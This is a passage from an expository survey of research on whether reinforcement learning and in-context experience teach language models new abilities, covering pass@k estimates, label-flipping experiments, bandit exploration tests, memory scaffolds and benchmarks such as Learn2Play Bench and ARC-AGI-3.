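Imitation more than halved the Blocksworld score. Qi and colleagues point out that the example answers contained only finished plans, so the model had no reasoning to learn from. Reinforcement learning allowed any reasoning that led to a working plan. It used only 100 Blocksworld problems, but the model produced 76,800 plans for them over 150 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight samples of each.

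The results on the untrained tasks hardly support Qi and colleagues' view that the skill generalises. AlfWorld success didn't improve, and the gains on WebShop and TripCraft were about one percentage point. The best sign of transfer is on TripCraft, where the share of itineraries that met all of the user's explicit requirements rose from 14.8% to 25.7%, although nearly all of these itineraries failed on other grounds.

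### From GPT-4-class models to reasoning models

Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as the main cause of their advance. The training used problems that a program can check, mainly in mathematics, where it compares the final answer with a known solution, and in programming, where it runs tests on the code.

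Planning also improved. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 42.4% of the Blocksworld problems and o1-preview solved 97.8%. DeepSeek-V3 solved 44.8% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.2%. The DeepSeek comparison is more informative because DeepSeek built both models on the same base model, so the difference comes from later training.

This is much wider transfer than the small studies found, assuming the training didn't include many Blocksworld problems. But it was limited on TravelPlanner, where o1-preview scored 10.0% against GPT-4o's 7.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.2% against DeepSeek-V3's 2.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 45 travel problems did several times better than either reasoning model.

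### Counting rare successes

A single attempt can't distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, as in the errands example. If each sample has an independent probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ samples is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 2% of samples, its pass@1 is 2%. Its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 samples is correct, is $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. A model may therefore have an ability that doesn't appear in a single sample.

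In practice, $p$ is unknown. Researchers draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then estimate pass@k by

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, the estimate for $k = 5$ is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

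### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Trained models did better at small $k$, but base models usually caught up with or overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows one of their experiments, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition mathematics and then tested on 821 new problems of the same kind.

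| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model became nearly three times as likely to solve a problem in one try, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 tries shrank. On the AIME 2024 math contest, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and adds no new ones.

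Both effects can occur together. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 80% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but average pass@128 falls from 92% to 50%. The theoretical analysis of planning also found that the standard training method tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers.

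The evidence that training adds little coverage is stronger than the evidence that it removes any. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms, and all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, an easier benchmark (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). With scores this close to the maximum, neither the base model nor the trained models could lead by much.

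Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on text written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every $k$. This makes sense, because DeepSeek-R1 could solve problems that the Qwen model couldn't, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce every solution itself before the reward can reinforce it.

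Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school mathematics problems on which a small Qwen model's most probable answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. They then sampled the model from before this training 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5% with one try and 60% with four.

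This is clear evidence of elicitation for those problems, but the base model already solved them nearly a quarter of the time, so it needed little help from training. The result doesn't show what training does for problems that the base model almost never solves.

Part of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. In another small Qwen model, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened internal features related to layout, such as step breaks and the markers around an answer. When Du and colleagues artificially added these features to the model's activity before this training, the share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% achieved by training. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored format in scoring. A further 2,000 training steps also improved the answers themselves, raising accuracy regardless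 of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### A puzzle family that went from 0% to 100%

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems that the base model couldn't solve. They invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts any tape containing a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. The language was new, so its programs couldn't have been in the model's training data.

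The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the puzzles in 128 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed because every sample received zero reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the fraction of test tapes that a program handled correctly. This helped at first, but progress stalled with the rate of complete solutions still below 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly until the model solved the whole family.

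The partial credit probably mattered because it took the model from producing no complete solutions to producing a few. Each step used 16 samples for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 samples. If 0.5% of them were correct, the model would get about four successes per step to learn from.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on artificial sequences. Rewarding a model only for complete success couldn't take it beyond what its base model could already sample, but a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward could teach it behaviour that the base model almost never showed. The limit that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from pass-or-fail rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

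Sun and colleagues' models still generalized only in limited ways. In another set of tasks, which involved simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had practised separately, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

New abilities can also come from making familiar steps more reliable. If a task has five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, independently, it completes the task 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). If training raises each step to 70%, it completes the task 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by training models only on single operations in four artificial algebra systems and then giving them problems with two to five operations. The success rate on a long problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its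 steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues count the result as a new ability because a task that was practically out of reach becomes solvable. One could equally say that training elicited the ability to perform each step. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, so this part of the dispute is about what "ability" means, not what training does.

### When training adds and when it only sharpens

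The dispute is hard to settle mainly because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data they used for a commercial model's original training, or pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch, with 100 million weights each, on artificial arithmetic word problems. They could set a problem's difficulty by the number of operations it needed. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Separate copies of the model then went through reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges of difficulty.

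On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. On harder problems, the result depended on the training set. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, and the benefit extended to test problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

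Reinforcement learning also needed some starting point from pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular setting for the word problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to the setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although pretraining had included only the simplest problems in that setting.

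The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on how well pretraining covered the task. Where coverage was good, as with standard mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. On tasks just beyond that range, it can teach a model to combine known steps into solutions it couldn't previously find. The experiment used tiny models doing arithmetic, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to GPT models, but it explains why careful studies reached opposite conclusions.

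That explanation doesn't fully explain the Manufactoria result, because it implies that a puzzle the base model never solves in 128 tries should be too hard to learn from. Partial credit seems to have made learning possible by rewarding progress before the model found a complete solution. Whether a model can learn to solve a problem through training therefore depends on the reward as well as the model.

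### How much a rare success proves

Lucky guesses are a serious problem when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance of including the right number is 64%. Guessing could also favour base models, whose answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues checked whether models were reaching correct answers by lucky guesses. They removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that remained. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. For the hardest grade-school problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to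 pass every test. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the overall result, although the AIME check covered too few problems to show much about the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues dealt with guessing more thoroughly by counting an answer only if every step was correct.

Even if a model fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. This follows from the "rule of three": if the true success rate is roughly $3/n$, the chance of $n$ straight failures is only 5%. Failures across many problems are stronger evidence of a low success rate. If the base model's score of zero on the Manufactoria puzzles covers all 100 test puzzles, it represents 12,800 failures, which puts the average success rate below about 0.02%.

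Wang and colleagues use the rule of three to define ability. They treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below 2.3%, and within its ability if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one success in eight tries. By this standard, a problem that a model solves 2% of the time is beyond it, even though 128 tries would very likely produce a solution. The thresholds are useful for sorting problems, but they reflect how many samples the researchers chose to draw.

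A better comparison is with chance. The Blocksworld example from earlier, with three blocks, allows 18 different actions, including those that are illegal at a given moment. A program that wrote six actions at random would find the six-action plan about once in 34 million tries. A model that found it once in a thousand tries would be doing 34,000 times better, so it would clearly have some of the ability the task requires.

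A user with a verifier could find that plan by repeated sampling, after a thousand tries on average. Training can also use such rare successes, but slowly, because with eight samples per problem, more than 99% of the groups of eight samples would contain no valid plan to reinforce.

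## Learning by trial and error within a context and across attempts

Most users of a GPT model can change its context but not its weights. Models often do better when the context includes a few worked examples or the results of their own earlier attempts. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from its context or only recognises a familiar task.

### Do examples in the context teach anything?

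Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a review without a label for the model to classify. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts like this with random ones. They tested six language models on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, though GPT-3 was tested on only six of the sets. Scores rarely fell by more than 5 percentage points, and they mostly stayed well above the scores without examples. This suggests that the models were not learning how to judge reviews from the labelled examples, because wrong labels should then have ruined their answers.

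Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the reviews with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the examples mainly showed what sort of text to expect and which answers were possible, and the models could already tell a good review from a bad one.

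Random labels follow no rule, however, so a model that ignores them isn't failing to learn. Other experiments use strange labels that do follow a rule:

| Labels in the examples | Label for "a joy from start to finish" | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Recognition and learning together |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | Recognition of a familiar task |
| Unrelated | foo | Learning a new rule |
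| Reversed | negative | Learning a rule that contradicts the usual meaning |

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the examples but graded the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. The score of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it had largely adopted a rule that contradicted its training. GPT-3's score fell only to about the level of guessing.

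GPT-3 did much better with new labels than with reversed ones. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used numbers, letters and symbols as labels. With 16 examples, the largest version of GPT-3 did as well with these as with ordinary labels, and smaller versions did worse. With random labels, even the smallest version scored about 10 points above chance, and using a larger model or more examples did not improve the score. Small models can evidently recognise a task, but learning a new rule takes a larger model, and overriding the meaning of a familiar word is harder still.

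Wei and colleagues found that training Google's PaLM models to follow instructions made them better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following reversed ones. With reversed labels, PaLM models scored as low as 31% before this training, but none scored clearly below chance after it.

Model size only partly explains whether a model learns reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of film reviews, about what guessing would give. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned reversed labels on some tasks.

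*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a newer experiment that used pictures. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of a model with 235 billion weights by 27.2 points on cases that contradicted its training, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This suggests that the examples did more than show the answer format, because showing the format should have improved both kinds of case equally.

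On well-known datasets, part of the benefit of examples still comes from the model recognising material from its training. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples lead models to reproduce memorised training data, and that the example texts contribute most to this, even without their labels. When examples improved performance, the improvement correlated strongly with the amount of memorised material.

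Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that reading a context has the same effect on one block of a GPT-style network as removing the context and making a small change to some of the weights. Fixed weights therefore don't rule out learning. But the equivalence holds for any context, including one that only reminds the model of something it already knows, so it doesn't show whether the model learned anything from a particular prompt.

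A model that picks up a pattern from its context may also be unable to use it fully. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), even leading reasoning models only partly solved a task that depended on the layout of a space they had to infer from the context. They did best when the space was a simple line.

### Bandits and regret

In all these experiments, someone other than the model chose the examples. A model that learns by trial and error must also decide what to try, and an option that looks worse may be worth trying for the information it gives. The standard test of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, which people called one-armed bandits. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) traces the problem to a 1933 proposal by Thompson for modelling decisions in medical trials.

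The player has several arms, or options, and chooses one in each round. Arm $a$ pays a random reward with a fixed mean $\mu_a$, which the player doesn't know. The player sees the reward of the chosen arm and learns nothing about the others. If $\mu^*$ is the highest mean and $a_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}) = \sum_a (\mu^* - \mu_a)\, N_T(a)$$

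where $N_T(a)$ is the number of times the player chose arm $a$. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the definition uses mean rewards rather than actual payouts, which removes the luck of individual rounds and ensures that regret is never negative. A player who learns chooses bad arms less and less often, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

A "greedy" player, who always chooses the arm with the best average so far, can get stuck on the worse arm. Suppose a red button pays 1 point 60% of the time and a blue button pays 1 point 40% of the time. The player presses each once. Red pays nothing and blue pays a point, which happens in 16% of games (0.4 × 0.4). Red's average is now 0. Blue's average falls towards 0.4 but never reaches 0, so the player never presses red again. After 100 rounds, the player has pressed blue 99 times. Each of those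 presses earns 0.2 points less on average than pressing red would, so the regret is 19.8 points.

Established algorithms avoid this trap. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms the player has seldom tried, so the player would soon try Red again. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far.

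### GPT-4 and the five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. A game usually lasted 100 rounds. In each round, the prompt described the game and what had happened so far, and the model chose the next button.

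Five choices, with two options each, gave 32 prompt designs:

- The options were buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The prompt was neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploring with using what had worked.
- The history was a list of all past rounds or a summary with the number of presses and the average reward for each button.
- The model named one button or gave a probability for each.
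- The model answered at once or reasoned in writing first.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 often behaved like the greedy player. In more than 60% of 20 games of 500 rounds each, it pressed the best button a few times and then stopped pressing it.

Single changes to the prompt didn't fix this. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of 5 out of 10 games, each 100 rounds long. This happened in 6 games with a summary, 7 with a hint and 5 with written reasoning. Using all three together reduced the number to 3, and adding another reminder to reason at the end of the prompt reduced it to 0. Asking for probabilities also prevented these failures, but GPT-4 then kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had seen.

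The combination of hint, summary and reinforced written reasoning was the only set-up that explored adequately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested it again in 40 games of 200 rounds:

| Player | Games without the best button in the second half | Rounds spent on the button with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 47% | 100% |
| GPT-4 with hint, reasoning and full history | 12% | 75% |
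| GPT-4 with hint, reasoning and summary | 3% | 68% |
| UCB | 2% | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 66% |

This is a good example of elicitation because the ability appeared only when several aids were combined, though it is less clear which aids were essential. Krishnamurthy and colleagues emphasise the summary, which a program calculated for the model. They point out that a scaffold may be unable to provide a simple summary in a complex task, where the same situation seldom occurs twice. But the evidence for the summary is that about one game in 40 failed with it and five in 40 failed without it, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

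### Knowing the better choice and making it

A model might explore badly because it doesn't know what to do, or because it doesn't act on what it knows. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tried to distinguish these causes in Google's Gemma 2 models. In games with ten buttons and 50 rounds, the model with 2 billion weights tried 40% of the buttons on average when it used written reasoning, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%.

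When one button dominated the history, the smallest model also tended to copy it, choosing it 96% of the time even if its reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time but remained greedy.

Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. It identified the correct button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. A model can therefore reason correctly in writing and still not act on its conclusion.

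Greedy play does less harm in a short game. In games with 20 buttons and 50 rounds, trying each button once uses 40% of the rounds, and the two larger models finished with less regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues attribute the lower regret to the small number of rounds.

The simplest and most effective remedy was to have a program try every button once at the start. The largest Gemma model then performed nearly as well as UCB, which suggests that it could use the information from these trials but didn't collect it on its own.

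### Training models to explore

Training can also improve exploration. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model with reinforcement learning, which raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a 1-point bonus during training for each button the model tried for the first time raised the share from 50% to 70%. In a separate experiment, the model was trained to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB and ended up with about as little regret as UCB.

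Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier research on in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model with fixed weights improves by using the rewards recorded in its context. Transformers trained on records of reinforcement learning algorithms or experts at work could do this, and could also explore. These results show that the architecture can support exploration, but not whether an ordinary GPT model has learned it from text.

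In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) examined what reinforcement learning adds when they know exactly what the model learned beforehand. They trained small GPT models from scratch on 9 million written games. In a typical game, a key and a hammer lie beside a locked chest. The key opens an ordinary chest 80% of the time, but a small share of chests have changed and open only with the hammer. When the key fails, the cause could be bad luck or a changed chest.

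If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures of the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one try left, the key succeeds with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is better once $\pi$ exceeds about 44%. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice before switching to the hammer.

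The games in the training text came from a player who switched with probability $\pi(k)$, and the models copied this behavior closely. They assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%, so the models became more likely to persist after one failure, when persisting was worthwhile, and more likely to switch after two.

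However, when the training text showed a timely switch in at most one of 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. The rewards kept reinforcing the key, so the switch became even rarer. With four or eight times as much training, though, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

As in the training of planners, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all fail. The best predictor of whether a model learned to switch to the hammer was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. This suggests that some abilities that reinforcement learning seems unable to teach only need more training, at least in very small models like these.

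Runs that learned to switch tools usually learned to do so for every kind of obstacle tested. Of 210 runs, 53 learned it for all nine kinds, 19 for only some and 138 for none. In one run, the model became far more likely to choose the alternative tool for a particular obstacle, even though it had never tried that tool on that obstacle during training.

### How recent reasoning models explore

Reasoning models can still rely too heavily on what they expect. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) describes bandit problems in which the names of the options either hint at the best one or mislead. In the basic version with three options and helpful names, Qwen3-32B's regret was zero by turn 9, and it had tried only one option. With misleading names, its regret was 0.79, where values near 1 mean that the model stuck almost entirely to bad options, and it had tried 1.7 options on average.

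Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did better, with a regret of 0.13 for helpful names and 0.27 for misleading ones. But with five options, its regret for misleading names rose to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the options. Qwen's perfect score with helpful names shows that a model can do well on a test of exploration without exploring.

Such expectations help less in games with unfamiliar rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, a player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. The ARC-AGI-3 games have a similar purpose. Each player in *Learn2Play Bench* tried each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest games. The table shows scores out of 100, with every model run in the OpenCode scaffold. "Gain" is the average score in the last two or three attempts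 minus the average in the first two or three.

| Player | Best attempt | All attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher scores than any model, but this comparison favours people. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the top row for people combines the best record from each game rather than describing any one person, whereas the models' scores are averages over three trials. Astra gained as much from experience as the best students did, and its average score was higher.

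People also seemed to explore more than models. When a game stayed the same, consecutive attempts had a similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for models. After a worse attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for models. Models tended to repeat a strategy that partly worked. In one run, Claude Opus 5 concluded after several failures that it couldn't make more valuable gems, and went back to known recipes.

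Learning the rules didn't always lead to good plans. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which guests had to avoid which rooms, then assigned rooms one at a time until no safe room remained for a later guest. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

### Ways of keeping what a model has learned

A model loses whatever it works out in its context when that context ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to "long-term memory loss". To keep what the model learned, a scaffold can save some of it for later, or developers can change the model's weights.

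| Method | What it keeps | When the model uses it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Every earlier action and result | In each new attempt, as long as the record fits | The oldest attempts drop out, and long prompts cost more |
| Reflexion | Short written lessons from each attempt | In each new attempt | A mistaken lesson becomes an instruction |
| Voyager | Pieces of working code | When a new task calls for a similar skill | The code may rely on conditions that no longer hold |
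| Agentic context engineering | An edited collection of strategies | In later tasks | An edit may remove a detail or preserve an error |
| Weight updates | Changes inside the network | In every answer | New training may damage earlier abilities |

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model review each attempt and write down what to do differently. In the errands example, the model might write a short, useful note such as "The bank was shut at 4:35, so go there first." But if it instead writes that the bank is shut in the afternoon, it may avoid the bank altogether and never discover the mistake.

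Voyager, also from 2023, is a scaffold for playing Minecraft that stores skills as programs it can reuse and combine. A program for getting to a shop before closing time would save the model from working out the route each day, as long as the opening hours stayed the same.

Agentic context engineering (ACE), introduced in 2025, maintains a structured "playbook" through small additions and corrections instead of repeatedly rewriting the whole text. For example, the model could add a bank's new opening hours without losing its notes about the post office.

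Li and colleagues compared several methods on their games. Agent Workflow Memory saves sequences of steps from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank saves general lessons from both successes and failures. These two are related to Voyager and ACE, which the study didn't test. It also included EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions and a small program that extracts the state of the game.

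| What carries over between attempts | Kimi K3: all attempts | Kimi K3: gain | Claude Opus 5: all attempts | Claude Opus 5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full record | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |

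For Kimi K3, keeping the full record worked at least as well as any other method. Li and colleagues explain that a summary can turn a guess into a rule, while the full record keeps the evidence that would correct it. In a game about combining ingredients, EvoTest responded to one failed combination by adding a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. But for Claude Opus 5, Reflexion did about as well as the full record, and EvoTest had a higher average. Keeping a full record would also become impractical after hundreds of attempts.

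Agent Workflow Memory did worst among the methods that kept anything from earlier attempts. It ignores failed attempts, which in these games contain much of the information about the hidden rules. This result may not be evidence against Voyager, whose programs are meant for skills the model has already mastered.

Scores depended heavily on the scaffold around the memory. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 41.1 in OpenCode and 54.8 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and its gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2. A low learning score may therefore reflect the program that manages the model's experience, just as a low planning score can reflect the prompt.

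Agents can also revise scaffolds. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads another's logs and edits its prompts, tools, procedures and memory. In software tasks, for example, the logs showed that the working agent often saved its changes in a way that left the submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised its success rate by more than 2%. To avoid rules that fit only one task, ReCreate collects proposed edits from several tasks and keeps those that seem generally useful.

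A model can learn things from weight updates that it doesn't learn from examples in its context. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a task in which the model must answer whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but with "yes" and "no" swapped. Examples in the prompt had little success, while fine-tuning did much better, especially when combined with examples. But new training can overwrite what the network learned earlier, a problem studied since 1989 as catastrophic interference or forgetting. A faulty change to billions of weights is also harder to find and remove than a faulty note.

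### Controls that separate learning from luck

Li and colleagues controlled for repeated guessing with a version that gave the model the same number of attempts but no memory of earlier ones. Without memory, gains were close to zero for Kimi K3 and negative for Claude Opus 5, so repetition alone can't explain the gains of 11 to 17 points with a full record of earlier attempts. Average gains can still be misleading. EvoTest had a high average with Kimi K3 but almost no gain, perhaps because the model did well from the start or learned most of what it could very early.

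False feedback tests whether the content of the feedback matters. In the errands simulation, a tester could report that the bank was shut when it was open. A model that learns from results should start going there earlier, while one that guesses would carry on as before. Random labels test the same thing for examples in a prompt, and they showed that GPT-3 depended little on correct labels. The false report has to be believable, because a capable model might reject one that conflicts with everything else in the record, which would show good judgement rather than a failure to learn.

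Feedback can also give away the answer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an experiment with two kinds of feedback. One is the kind a customer gives by confirming that a problem is solved, and the other supplies the right answer after the work is done. The experiment also includes a version of the agent without memory. Improvement after the first kind of feedback would be stronger evidence of learning by trial and error, because the model would have to find the right answer itself. All the feedback in the experiment was accurate, which is rarely true in a real workplace.

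Changing a task between attempts shows whether a model learned a rule or memorised a sequence of actions. Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout but kept the hidden rule the same. Claude Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per attempt with these changes and 4.1 without them. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points without changes to 2.2 with them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 3.7 to 1.8. In Codex, however, Sol improved by 2.7 points per attempt with changes and 2.5 without. Weaker systems sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

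### Can models learn on the job?

People get better at a job over months, partly by picking up things that nobody writes down. A GPT model's weights normally don't change during everyday use, so each new conversation starts from the same point unless a scaffold saves what happened in earlier ones. Saved notes help only if the model recognises what was important, records it correctly and finds it again when needed. On this view, models will keep making beginners' mistakes in jobs that depend on experience, however well they do on separate tasks.

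*Learn2Play Bench* provides good evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Models with fixed weights learned unfamiliar rules from experience and carried what they learned into later attempts, sometimes in changed surroundings. Hao and colleagues also found that, on tasks set aside for testing, their revised scaffolds did better than scaffolds designed by people. Saved experience can therefore produce lasting improvement without new training. But five or ten attempts at a game provide much less experience than several months in a job, and developers of ReCreate agents need tasks whose results a program can check.

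*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses tasks that are closer to real work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments. In one task, an engineer reviews an old chip design, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Its weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes and skills across all 120 tasks.

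Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, did best of the 17 set-ups. It passed 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each, and 47.7% when it could try again after feedback on a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex went from 27.8% to 33.2%. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. Some of this improvement would probably have come from a second try without feedback.

The low scores don't by themselves show an inability to learn, because the assignments are hard and one failure ends the task. With feedback, Claude completed all five assignments in only 23% of tasks. But its pass rates on the assignments it reached were 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, from first to fifth, so its success rate didn't fall steadily. These figures can't demonstrate learning either, because the tasks in which Claude reached the later assignments were probably the ones that suited it from the beginning.

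To measure the value of experience, researchers would have to rerun the same agents, erasing their notes and skills before each task. *Continual Learning Exam* describes this comparison but doesn't include it, so nobody yet knows how much of Claude's 47.7% depended on what it had learned from earlier tasks.

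## Learning unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI-3 results

A task such as reviewing a chip design draws on both what an agent has just learned and what it already knew. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed ARC-AGI-3 to separate the two. It is a set of 135 puzzle games published in March 2026. The designers invented every game and left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so a player has almost nothing familiar to rely on.

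### What a player faces

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. People see the grid as a picture, while a language model receives it as text. Nothing moves until the player acts, and each game allows some of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell.

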